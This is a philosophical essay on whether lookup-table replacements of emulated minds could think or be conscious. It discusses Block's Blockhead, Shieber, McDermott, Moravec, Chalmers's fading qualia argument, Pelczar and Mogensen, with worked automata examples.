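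Shieber's limit applies to a history-indexed table. Hall's state-carrying table wouldn't stop after 27 seconds, but its size would limit what the em could remember. Fixed facts about the em, such as its temper, native language and childhood, can be built into every row without lengthening the key. Only things that could have gone differently since the table began running take up bits in the key. At Shieber's rate, a 400-bit key has room for about 24 seconds of conversation if none of it is used for sensory input. So the largest table possible on Lloyd's figures might produce someone with a recognisable character and all their old memories, who forgot each new remark within half a minute.

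### A table that grows with use

HashEms avoid this explosion because their table can't have more rows than the number of computations the city has run. One em that adds a row every tenth of a second would produce about 32 billion rows in a century. If each row holds a new billion-bit memory, the record takes up about four million terabytes, which is only about 3% of Lloyd's figure for the world's computers in 2002. Storing only what changed from one row to the next would presumably make it much smaller.

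The tables in working HashLife programs grow in the same way. The notes *Implementation of HashLife* describe a program in which about 90% of table lookups succeed and each failure adds one entry. When memory fills up, the program deletes some entries. HashEms could do this too, because the emulator can always recompute a deleted entry.

The four cases come out differently:

- **Part of a mind.** Engineers could build a complete table for a neuron or a very simple circuit. For anything larger they could store only the cases that had come up.
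- **A whole mind.** A complete table exists only in imagination. A mind that looks up some of its steps and computes the rest could exist, if emulations can.
- **Dealings between minds.** A complete table would be even further out of reach, because the key for two billion-bit memories has two billion bits, and the number of rows is squared. A partial table could exist for exchanges between copies, or for routine exchanges if the engineers accepted approximate matches.
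- **The whole city.** A complete table is impossible if the city's exports depend on much of what has reached it from outside. A partial table could exist, but exact matches would be even rarer than for Ada and Ben, except when someone reran the whole city from a saved copy.

The last case has an exception. If outsiders only ever sent the city one of a thousand fixed questions, and the city always answered a given question the same way, a table of a thousand rows would completely reproduce its outward behaviour. Anyone could build that table today. It would give the same answers as a city of millions, but hardly anyone would think it contained a population.

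### Does it matter that nobody could build one?

Whether a complete table could be built matters a good deal when we ask what to conclude from someone's behaviour. Anything in our universe that talks sensibly for a few minutes, on any subject the other person chooses, is almost certainly not reading its replies from such a table. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, defend Turing's test on these grounds. They take Turing to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks, so a machine that couldn't exist here is no counterexample. Shieber likewise concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the test.

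Hall's question is different because he tells us what is inside the box, so nobody has to infer it from conversation. The table is meant to challenge a view about what a mind is, and such a view has to cover merely possible systems as well as real ones. Suppose someone defines a bridge as anything that gets people across a river. A giant who carried them over would fit the definition without being a bridge, so the definition is wrong even though there are no giants. Block answers the size objection in this way. He argues that the mere logical possibility of an unintelligent machine that can respond sensibly refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to do so. Yudkowsky also notes that the table wouldn't fit in our universe, and sets the problem aside "for philosophical purposes".

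Block adds that his machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. Shieber seems to be right about this, but Block's case doesn't depend on the machine being physically possible. Block also points out that the laws that rule it out concern storage and the speed of light, not psychology. If much denser storage were possible, the same table could be built, and it is hard to see why a difference in storage limits should change whether it had a mind.

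*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) grants that some lookup-table substitutes may be "merely conceivable". A more ambitious reply makes efficiency part of what we mean by thinking. Block discusses a version based on a remark by the AI pioneers Newell and Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Shieber's version, which he calls the compact conception, counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. When a conversation doubles in length, a program that takes notes needs roughly twice as much room for them, whereas a table with 10<sup>120</sup> rows needs 10<sup>240</sup>. On this view the table isn't intelligent, because it only stores answers, much as a student who had memorised every possible sum wouldn't know how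 to add.

The reply has some appeal because a program that talks like a person and fits in a reasonable space can't store an answer for every possible conversation. It must somehow represent what the conversation is about and work out what follows, and several critics of Searle's Chinese room have argued that understanding would lie in this process. But Block points out that anyone who adds an efficiency condition has conceded his main point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition is either too weak or too strong. It may be too weak if a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, since a sufficiently clever table might qualify, and too strong if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, since human brains may only delay it.

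Block's last objection comes close to Hall's starting point. Block imagines a computer that reproduces your behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Its workload needn't grow exponentially, but he doubts that it would be intelligent, and he extends this doubt to machines that simulate your neurons or your psychology. If he were right, the neuron-by-neuron em would already lack a mind, so the table couldn't remove one. Shieber reports that Block later said the psychological version of this claim "goes too far".

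Efficiency is also more plausible as a condition on thinking than on experience. We might refuse to say that someone knows Spanish if they take a year to find each word, but a headache would still hurt if the brain producing it were wasteful. Hall's first question is about experience, so anyone defending the efficiency condition would have to explain why storage matters to experience. The most likely explanation is that a compact system needs inner states that affect one another in the right ways. In that case, experience depends on those states and efficiency is only a sign of them, so the defence becomes a form of causal-organisation functionalism.

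Even if the efficiency condition is right, it rules out only the table that nobody could build. A HashEm's table grows no faster than the record of what its emulator has computed, so the HashEm passes Shieber's storage test even though much of its life is looked up rather than computed.

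## Is the right output enough for a mind?

In their introduction to the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a problem for Turing's test. Someone could in principle build a machine with a dictionary of replies for every situation, and it would pass the test just by looking up what to say. That isn't what most people mean by thinking. McDermott quotes their argument that a better definition of thinking would have to take account of how the machine comes up with its answers.

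### Block's machine

Block gave the first thorough version of the argument in 1981. He starts with everything that two people could type to each other in an hour, which is a finite set because typing speed is limited. A large team of programmers picks out the "sensible strings", the conversations in which one party's replies are all reasonable. To make these replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. They record all the sensible strings on tape.

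A judge types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say and a branch for each thing the judge could say next.

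Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. In a footnote, Block says that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary, so the tape's origin isn't what disqualifies the machine.

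He is arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The older objections to behaviourism don't refute this view. An actor can show pain without feeling any, so pain can't be a matter of behaviour alone, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. The machine can respond sensibly without being intelligent because it has no mental states at all, not even the wish to pretend. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, report that the philosopher Frank Jackson named the machine "Blockhead". They also point out that it counts against every theory, including input-output functionalism, on which two beings with the same dispositions to behave must have the same psychology.

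Block allows that a mind could work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but, as their psychologists and ours discover, process information differently. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, for instance, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Denying that the Martians are intelligent would be chauvinism. Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, searching a store of ready-made ones, isn't intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the search lacks. But we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that implies paper clips are alive.

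### From intelligence to experience

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. Hall's first question is about experience, and a being could have experience without intelligence, or intelligence without experience. A mouse presumably feels pain although it can't hold a conversation, so someone could agree with everything Block says about Blockhead and still wonder whether it feels pain.

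Ruling out the headaches requires another premise. One candidate is that experience also depends on a kind of inner processing that the table lacks. Complexity alone can't be what distinguishes that kind, because a mouse's pain probably takes less complex processing than a conversation about politics. A more modest premise is that the machine's behaviour was our only reason for crediting it with feelings, and that we lose this reason when we learn that its complaints are read from a tape. This would leave us with no grounds for believing in the headache, but it wouldn't show that there isn't one.

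Block has also argued directly about experience, rather than reasoning, with a table small enough to build. He was criticising a theory by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, who explain seeing by how a person's sensations change as they move. Block describes someone who is legally blind and sees roughly what you would see with half a ping-pong ball over each eye. This person is also paralysed and can control only a few movements, such as blinking. So few connections between sensation and movement remain that someone could write them all down and program them into an ordinary laptop. The theory would then imply that the laptop has experiences like the patient's. Nobody can dismiss this argument because of the table's size, but it does rely on our finding the laptop's experiences absurd, and a determined defender of the theory could accept them.

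According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block thinks that carrying out the right computation is enough for intelligence, whatever the machine is made of, but not for experience. On that view, Hall's neuron-by-neuron em would think, and replacing it with a lookup table would end that thinking. It would be an open question whether the em felt anything even before the replacement.

### Is something wrong with the behaviour?

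The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and that its inner processes are irrelevant. If so, Block's example actually supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, the inner processes may be chaotic.

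We can easily find something missing from the behaviour of a machine that only types. To the objection that a machine running last year's tape couldn't discuss this year's news, Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. But a castaway could read a newspaper if someone handed him one, and he could fetch the coconut he had just mentioned. Block's machine can't look at or act on anything it talks about. If knowing English includes abilities like these, we can tell from the machine's behaviour alone that it doesn't know English.

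Hall's table doesn't have this fault. It takes in signals from all the senses and controls the muscles, so the em can read the newspaper and fetch the coconut. Block had already argued that programmers could extend his own method to a whole robot, as long as its senses could deliver only finitely many different signals in a given time. To show that finite senses don't rule out intelligence, he imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a grid of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. Hall also assumes finitely many signals when he encodes everything that reaches the senses as one large number.

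Hall stipulates that the em behaves faultlessly, so a behaviourist of Ben-Yami's kind would apparently have to accept that it has a mind. Ben-Yami's reply may explain what is wrong with Blockhead, which communicates by keyboard, but it is no reason to reject Hall's table.

### How a compiler could make the table

McDermott thinks we should credit the table with a mind if we would credit an ordinary program with one. He supposes that cognitive science eventually produces a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha. He assumes that this model would have beliefs and the rest of an ordinary psychology, but leaves aside whether it would be conscious. He then proves that a compiler (a program that translates and optimises other programs) could turn the model into a table through a series of meaning-preserving transformations. He sees no plausible point in the series at which the intelligence would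 vanish, so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had. If this argument works, it should apply to experience as well, because anyone who thinks that Hall's neuron-by-neuron em is conscious could start with the em instead of the model of Bertha and conclude that the em's table is conscious too.

The model runs in a loop. It reads a remark, reacts to it using a store of facts, types a reply, updates the store and waits for the next remark. McDermott transforms it as follows.

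| Transformation | What the compiler does | What the program still does during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Adds a running count of the time left, so that the loop can repeat only finitely often in an hour | Everything it did before |
| Unfolding | Writes out another copy of the loop in place of the instruction to repeat it | Everything it did before |
| Input anticipation | Makes a separate copy of the reaction for each remark the judge could type | The whole reaction, in the copy for the actual remark |
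| Randomness elimination | Makes any random choices in advance | The rest of the reaction, with the same choices every time |
| Partial evaluation | Carries out the reaction in each copy, where the remark and the facts are now fixed, and keeps only the results | Types the stored reply |
| Renaming and flattening | Gives each remark its own label, then turns choices nested inside other choices into a single list | Finds the entry that matches the conversation so far |

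The steps in the first three rows seem harmless. They make the program enormously longer, but someone who talks to it still sets off the same reaction as before. Randomness elimination removes some variety, but no judge could detect the loss in a single conversation. But partial evaluation takes the reaction out of the conversation. If a judge asks what 347 plus 702 is, the original program adds the numbers. After partial evaluation, the program only has an instruction to print 1,049, because the compiler has already done the addition. Partial evaluation has therefore removed the thinking before the compiler flattens the choices into a list, so the flattening doesn't disturb any.

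McDermott notes that a judge would become suspicious if Bertha did long division as quickly as addition, so the table has to store when each character should appear. A judge who asks the machine to divide 40,803 by 203 has to wait, because Bertha would have needed time to work it out, but the machine isn't dividing anything during that time.

McDermott says that optimising compilers make changes of this sort all the time, such as loop unrolling. If a program repeats an instruction many times, the compiler can write the instruction out three times in a row, so that the program checks less often whether to stop. This example makes his case look stronger than it is, because the unrolled program carries out the instruction as many times as the original, whereas partial evaluation removes work from the running program. Both changes "preserve meaning" in the sense that the same inputs still produce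 the same outputs. But the dispute is about whether the same outputs are enough for a mind, so a proof that the outputs stay the same can't settle it. McDermott could reply that the compiler might remove the work one tiny operation at a time, so that no single removal would seem to matter, but the theorem adds little to that argument from gradual change.

The store of facts also disappears. The original program has a single record that Bertha's husband is called Herb, which it looks up whenever he comes up. As the compiler works out the replies, it copies the name into each one that needs it, and eventually it discards the store. McDermott calls the result "behaviorist heaven", because any statement about what Bertha believes is now equivalent to a gigantic list of statements about what she would say. An input-output functionalist can be satisfied with that, but a causal-organisation functionalist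 will notice that the belief no longer causes anything. If an engineer changed "Herb" to "Harold" in the original program, all of Bertha's answers about her husband would change together. In the table, the engineer would have to change each answer separately, and could change some without affecting the rest.

McDermott is more convincing when he argues against some of the reasons people give for dismissing the table. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare it with someone who can find a square root only by looking it up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that the comparison treats the search routine as a person, then attributes that person's lack of understanding to the whole system. If the system remembers anything, it remembers that the judge set it three sums, and not that it looked up its replies.

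McDermott also argues that a tree of possible conversations needn't be trivial. Any computer that runs for an hour follows one path through a finite tree of possible states, and a complicated program will almost certainly never repeat a state. A diagram of the tree shows which state follows which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next or what a state consists of. He calculates that a pattern of about 50,000 bits would be enough to distinguish every state in an hour's conversation with Bertha, and the pattern could contain organised facts about Herb or the settings of a neural network. He concedes that the plain table, which just looks up strings, could still be called trivial.

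### Could someone recover the program from the table?

Moravec went further than McDermott and held that a complete table could be conscious. In a mailing-list message of August 1999, he adds a clock to the usual conversation table. Every millisecond the table takes in a letter or a silence and puts out a letter or a silence, so it can ask whether anybody is there after a long pause. He pictures the table as a tree with one active point, which moves down a level at each tick along the branch that matches the latest input. In his view, the pattern of output letters makes the table who it is, and the table is a conscious being if those letters form coherent conversations that show memory, learning and feelings.

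A few days earlier, Finney had reported Moravec's reasoning. Someone could build the table by putting every possible conversation to a conscious program and recording its answers. Moravec thought that someone could also deduce every detail of the program from the table, because the table contains so much information. If each can be recovered from the other, he suggested, they are essentially the same calculation, with the complexity moved from the program to the data. Finney wasn't convinced that the program could always be recovered, since some private thoughts might never affect any reply.

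Automata theory can settle this. A program is deterministic if it always does the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state. For any deterministic program with finitely many states, two input histories are equivalent if the program's later outputs would be the same after either of them, whatever inputs came next. If all equivalent histories are grouped together, the groups can serve as the states of a new machine, because the current group and the next input determine both the output and the next group.

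The new machine behaves exactly like the original program. No machine with the same behaviour can have fewer states, because a smaller machine would have to be in the same state after two histories from different groups, and would then give a wrong output for one of them on some later inputs. Every other machine with this behaviour can be made from the smallest one by splitting states into several versions, adding states it never reaches, or both. The mathematician Edward Moore published an early form of this result in 1956, also in *Automata Studies*.

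A complete table lists the output for every history, so anyone with the table could in principle work out the groups and recover the smallest machine exactly. They couldn't recover any further detail, because programs that differ only in such detail produce the same table.

Two small programs each report whether they have received an odd or an even number of inputs. One counts up to 3 and then returns to 0, reporting "even" at 0 and 2 and "odd" at 1 and 3. The other flips a single flag at every input.

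| Inputs so far | Counter | Flag | Report from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | down | even |
| 1 | 1 | up | odd |
| 2 | 2 | down | even |
| 3 | 3 | up | odd |
| 4 | 0 | down | even |

The counter is in different states after two inputs and after four, but its reports from then on will be the same in both cases. States 0 and 2 therefore belong in one group, and so do 1 and 3. The smallest machine has two states:

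| State | Report | State after the next input |
|---|---|---|
| A | even | B |
| B | odd | A |

This is the flag program. Someone who has only the reports can't tell whether the counter or the flag produced them, because the difference between 0 and 2 in the counter never affects its reports.

Finney was right that the original program can't always be recovered, though people would lose less than his example suggests. A complete table covers every possible input, including every tactful question and every threat, so a secret leaves no trace in it only if no input could bring the secret out, even as a blush or a slight hesitation. If the em could truthfully say which answer it had just considered and rejected, the table has to distinguish between the possible rejected answers. Hall's table also records the signals to every muscle ten times a second, so little would stay hidden. It can still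 lose something like a tune that runs through a person's head and is gone before it can affect anything, even though most people would say they had heard the tune.

A table loses more of Bertha's memories if it only has to cover a limited time. In the last second of an hour-long conversation, most of what Bertha remembers can no longer affect what she says, so a table that covers only that hour can treat nearly all histories alike, even though a real Bertha would still have her memories.

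Moravec might answer that we should choose the simplest program that fits the table. But the simplest program for the odd and even reports is the flag, which would be the wrong choice if the counter had produced them. He could also stop relying on recovery. In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) holds that an interpretation is what connects a mechanism with an inner experience, and he accepts every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer. The table would then qualify easily, but so would a great many things that nobody suspects of having a mind, so this defence gives no special reason to think that the table has one.

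Even if we could recover what the lookup tables replaced, that wouldn't be enough for a mind. An architect can draw a complete plan of a house, and a builder can use it to build the house again, but the plan itself doesn't keep out the rain.

### What it takes to run the same program

According to the philosopher David Chalmers, a physical system carries out a computation only if its causal structure mirrors "the formal structure of the computation" (quoted in Finney, 2001). In *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?* (2001), Corbin argued that playing back a stored series of states produces no experience. Finney, replying to Corbin, thought that Chalmers's requirement ruled out a mere recording but not a complete table, which would also have responded correctly to other inputs. Corbin doubted that the complete table would meet the requirement either.

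Whether the table carries out the computation depends on how much detail the formal structure includes. If each state of the computation is a single label with no parts, the table does carry it out, since the table for odd and even goes from A to B and back as it should. Chalmers thinks a mind needs more than this. He describes computations as *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of parts, each with its own value. Rules specify how the next value of each part depends on the input and on the present values of the parts. A physical system carries out the computation only if it has a separate physical part for each item on the list, and these parts affect one another as the rules require. This has to hold for every combination of values the parts could have had, including those that never occur.

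Suppose the counter stores its number in two switches, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right-hand switch flips at every input, and the left-hand switch flips only if the right-hand one is on when the input arrives. The table for odd and even has no part that corresponds to the left-hand switch, so it doesn't carry out this computation even though all its reports are correct.

A history-indexed table for a whole mind fails in the same way. It consists of a vast list of outputs and a record of everything that has reached the senses. A scientist who had the original emulation could use the record to work out what each neuron would be doing, but no part of the table does what the neuron did. Silencing one neuron in the emulation would change how the neurons it connects to behave, but the table has no part that could be silenced to the same effect. Finney was right that the table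 responds properly to every input, but he overlooked what Chalmers requires of the inner parts.

Finney also objected that Chalmers assumes each part must occupy a particular region of space, which would exclude people, since we move around. Another member of the mailing list, Jacques Mallah, replied that the regions could move, but agreed that the condition was still too strict because it would exclude a possible computer whose elements passed through one another. Ems would also need a looser condition, because an operating system may move their data around in memory. It might be enough that someone could alter each part without altering the others.

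Chalmers's test shows only that the table isn't running Bertha's program. Block's Martians don't run our programs either, yet they have minds. Anyone who concludes that the table has no mind must therefore also hold that searching a list isn't one of the programs that produce minds. Block relied on intuition to rule out list searching. Chalmers's account gives his view some support by identifying a specific feature that the search lacks, which is inner parts that affect one another.

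### Does a memory help?

Corbin quotes Finney's earlier defence of the table. Finney argues that a table's index, written as a binary number, presumably carries as much information as a brain does, and that experience causes changes in the index just as it causes changes in the brain. Corbin hoped that someone could refute this, but put off trying. The argument is a weak defence of the history-indexed table, whose index only records past inputs. It better supports Hall's state-carrying table, though how much better depends on what the memory number encodes.

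If the engineers make the memory number as short as possible, it is just a label for a group of equivalent histories. The table is then the smallest machine with the right behaviour and has none of the inner parts that Chalmers requires. But suppose that the number has a separate digit, or set of digits, for each part of the original. For the counter, this gives a table with four rows:

| Memory now | Memory after one input | Memory after two inputs |
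|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 |

For now, we consider only the first two columns. If someone changes the left-hand digit, turning 01 into 11, the next lookup gives 00 instead of 10. The counter with two switches would have done the same. The table has both parts, and they depend on each other in the right way, so it seems to pass Chalmers's test.

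The last column shows what happens if the engineers save lookups by advancing two inputs per lookup. The numbers are still correct, but the left-hand digit now flips every time, whereas the counter's left-hand switch flips only when the right-hand one is on. The table still reaches the right states, but the right-hand part no longer influences the left-hand one.

Hall's table advances in steps of a tenth of a second, long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of several neurons. Even if its memory number described every neuron, and each was in the right state at the end of every step, many of the influences that would have produced those states wouldn't occur anywhere in the machine. A table with steps of a tenth of a millisecond would keep nearly all of those influences, and it would be much harder to say what was missing.

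Even this table would differ from the emulation in how one neuron affects another. In the emulation, a neuron changes because of signals from the neurons connected to it. The table matches the entire memory number at once and replaces it with a new one, so every change in the simulated brain goes through the same lookup. Altering one neuron would still affect only the neurons that it would have affected in the emulation, and Chalmers's formal conditions concern those dependencies. To reject the table, a causal-organisation functionalist would have to add that each influence must travel by its own route. Engineers could meet that condition by giving every neuron its own small table, and the result would be an ordinary emulation that looks up some of its arithmetic.

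## If the replacement is gradual, at what point would experience stop?

The tables in an emulation can range from a small one for each neuron to a single one for the whole mind. In August 1999 Finney asked what happens in between, in a puzzle based on a suggestion in Moravec's *Mind Children*. He imagines a cellular automaton running a conscious program. The computer saves time, as HashLife does, by looking up the results for patches of cells it has already worked out. This seems a harmless optimisation when the patches are small, but they can grow until one covers the whole automaton and the computer is only looking up results.

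Anyone who thinks the program was conscious at the start but not at the end has to explain when its experience stopped, and whether it stopped suddenly or gradually. Both answers are awkward. If it stopped suddenly, replacing slightly more of the program made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, at some stage an em had lost half its experience but still told its friends that everything looked as bright as ever.

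### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, had already worked through this choice for a brain whose neurons are replaced by silicon chips. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defends *organisational invariance*, the principle that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

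His first argument, about fading qualia, goes like this:

1. Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon system could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience. Chalmers calls this system Robot.
2. Then there could be a series of systems between the person and Robot, each with a chip in place of one more neuron. Every chip gives the outputs its neuron would have given, so all the systems have the same organisation and behave alike.
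3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.
4. It doesn't vanish at a single step. If it did, swapping one neuron for a chip and back could turn a whole field of experience off and on, and the laws of nature would contain a break unlike any we know of.
5. It doesn't fade, because someone in the middle of the series would then be badly wrong about their own experience.
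6. So Robot is conscious after all.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. He is rational and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels and can't find out. Chalmers grants that this is logically possible, but thinks it very unlikely that the world works that way. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe keeps his abilities. Robot is less of a puzzle, because if it has no experience, "there is nobody in there to be wrong".

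John Searle suggested that someone like Joe might know what was happening. Joe would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief has to correspond to something in the brain. Joe's remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the replacement, so nothing in his brain could correspond to the horrified thought that he is going blind.

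The fading argument leaves open whether Robot might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers tries to rule this out with a second argument, about dancing qualia. Suppose their experiences do differ, and the brain is replaced a tenth at a time. Red can't turn into blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers then imagines adding the chips that make the difference to the first system as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two circuits. Each flip changes the subject's experience, perhaps from red to blue and back. But the organisation stays the same, so the subject never thinks "that apple just changed colour", even when looking straight at it. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake. He limits the switch to a small part of the brain because someone might say that switching half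 of it creates a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

### Merging the chips

Chalmers requires only that a chip replacing a neuron have "the right input/output function". The chip could therefore use a lookup table, and neuroscientists already have such tables for single model neurons. His requirement for each neuron is the same one an input-output functionalist sets for a whole mind. If his argument works, a brain made of a hundred billion lookup tables, one for each neuron, has the same experiences as the original.

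The engineers can then merge the tables. Suppose cells A and B receive the same signal and each fires one step later. A third cell, C, fires one step after that if both A and B fired, and only C's signal leaves the group.

| Arrangement | What it stores for the next step | Rows | What happens if someone silences A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate tables | A and B | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | C stops firing |
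| One merged table with a full record | A and B | 8 | C stops firing |
| One merged table, trimmed | One digit for both | 4 | Nobody can silence A without B |

Since A and B always agree, an engineer who cares only about C's signal will drop one of them, which halves the table without changing the output for any possible input. But the trimmed table no longer has two parts that each make a difference to C, as the original group did. For this group, Chalmers's premise of preserved organisation held when the engineers introduced lookup and when they merged the tables, but it fails when the engineer trims the table.

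Chalmers discusses a similar merger, in which tiny people replace neurons and gradually take over one another's tasks until one of them does all the work. He thinks the experience would survive as long as they keep "written records of the state of each component" and these records affect one another as the neurons did. An employer paying for storage would have a strong reason to delete these records.

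### Could the subject be that wrong?

Once the engineers start trimming, Chalmers's principle no longer applies, but his point about Joe may still apply. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses that point to argue that even a table for a whole brain would be conscious. His example is Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that a lookup table (an automated Excel workbook) replaces the visual cortex and sends the rest of his brain the signals a natural one would send.

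A switch exchanges Blocky's workbook for your visual cortex, giving him an entirely natural brain, so he presumably sees as you do. If the workbook had given him no visual experience, he would have gone from blindness to sight in an instant, and flipping the switch repeatedly would make his vision come and go. But the rest of his brain gets the same signals throughout, and he believes he has been seeing normally all along. Pelczar thinks a sane, sober person can't be wrong about such a dramatic change. He concludes that Blocky could see before the exchange, and that the same reasoning extends to other kinds of experience and eventually to the whole brain.

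Blocky's case is a serious problem for causal-organisation functionalists who rely on Chalmers. The workbook has the wrong inner organisation, so they would expect Blocky's visual experience to be missing, or at least different. But if they say he is blind and hasn't noticed, they accept the kind of mistake they considered unbelievable in Joe's case, and they lose their best argument that a brain of chips would be conscious. If they say he sees, they accept that a table can replace a large part of a mind. They could reply that believing you see red partly consists of activity in the visual cortex, so Blocky says the words without having the belief. But someone who thinks experience requires living neurons could say the same about Joe.

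The step from Blocky to a table for the whole brain is harder. Only something with beliefs can be mistaken, so Pelczar needs the table to have beliefs. A causal-organisation functionalist can deny that it has any and say, as Chalmers does of Robot, that there is nobody there to be mistaken. So Pelczar argues separately that having a belief is a matter of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. His reasons are that we ordinarily take beliefs to directly cause the behaviour that leads us to attribute them, and that natural selection shaped brains mainly for the behaviour they produce. He admits that an opponent could still hold that how the brain produces that behaviour matters, if there were a good reason to think so.

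Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object that the table is static, because every entry was written in advance and only the active entry changes. Pelczar answers with a demon who writes down every possible state of your brain before you are born, then moves your brain from each state to the next by consulting the notebook. He says you would still have beliefs, so advance listing can't disqualify the table. This seems right, but in the demon's world you have a complete brain at every moment, with all its neurons in their proper states, while the active entry in a trimmed table may be little more than a serial number. The example therefore supports a state-carrying table with a full record better than it supports Block's machine.

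So the reasoning about mistakes carries over to tables as long as something in the system still forms beliefs in the ordinary way. After that, it can't settle whether experience continues unless one already accepts input-output functionalism about belief. Oddly, the point at which experience stops could then depend on the order of replacement, even when both orders end in the same table. If the engineers tabulate the senses first, an em's experience seems safe until they reach whatever forms its beliefs. If they start with the part that forms beliefs, experience could stop much earlier, because nobody would be left to be mistaken about it.

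### Vague boundaries and unnoticed loss

Finney's puzzle resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, the lack of an obvious stopping point doesn't show that experience never stops. This is a good reply to the argument that the final table must be conscious because every step towards it was small. Chalmers says it doesn't address his own argument, because he allows that experience might fade along a continuum and objects only to what the intermediate stages would be like.

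Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, applies vagueness to the middle of the series. He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one speck at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if experience is a pattern of brain activity, it may be indeterminate whether Joe, who is partway through the replacement, still has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other experience. In that case, Joe doesn't have faint experiences that he mistakes for vivid ones.

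Mogensen has to assume that experience belongs to a brain-wide pattern as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could begin with the neurons for vision and produce someone who definitely hears, definitely doesn't see and hasn't noticed the loss of sight. A functionalist can reject this holism (though Chalmers accepts a version of it) or deny that experience can have borderline cases. Chalmers and many others think there either is or isn't something it is like to have an experience, however dim it is. Mogensen replies that people evolved from single cells by small changes, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe in.

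Causal-organisation functionalists could use the same idea against the table. They could say that as the engineers trim, it becomes indeterminate whether the right organisation is still there, and therefore whether the em has any experience. This is probably their best answer to Finney, but it lets a biologically minded opponent make the same argument about neurons. The fading argument then no longer shows that a brain of chips is conscious.

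Other critics accept that experience could disappear without the subject noticing. According to Mogensen, Block thinks something is wrong with Joe because his introspection is misfiring, and that Chalmers begs the question by counting Joe as healthy just because his organisation is intact. Some real patients are also blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. His stronger reply is that the molecules in our brains change constantly while the organisation stays the same. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own experience might be changing all the time, and we would have no grounds for denying it.

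That reply works less well for lookup tables, since trimming does change the organisation. Practising a skill presumably changes a brain's organisation too, but people whose skills have changed can often tell that something is different, whereas Hall stipulates that an em never reports a difference.

### How much does a neuron do?

All of this assumes that a chip or a table could do a neuron's job, which the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that brain function depends on far more than all-or-nothing electrical signals. A neuron alters its own future responses as it works. A single branch can produce local spikes and release transmitter while rarely affecting the cell body. Chemicals such as nitric oxide act outside the synapses, and support cells called astrocytes help regulate the synapses. The brain's energy supply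 is also closely linked to its signalling. A substitute that did all this might have to be made of much the same material as a neuron.

Chalmers can reply that his principle is conditional. If silicon can't match a neuron, no silicon system has a brain's organisation, so the principle doesn't apply to any of them. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But this reply only defends the principle, and Hall needs an em that it applies to. A functionalist could add that an em's programmers don't have to wire anything into living tissue, so they can simulate the extra processes. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for under a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing. Tables make this worse, because five more variables with 20 values each would make the largest neuron table described earlier 3.2 million times as large.

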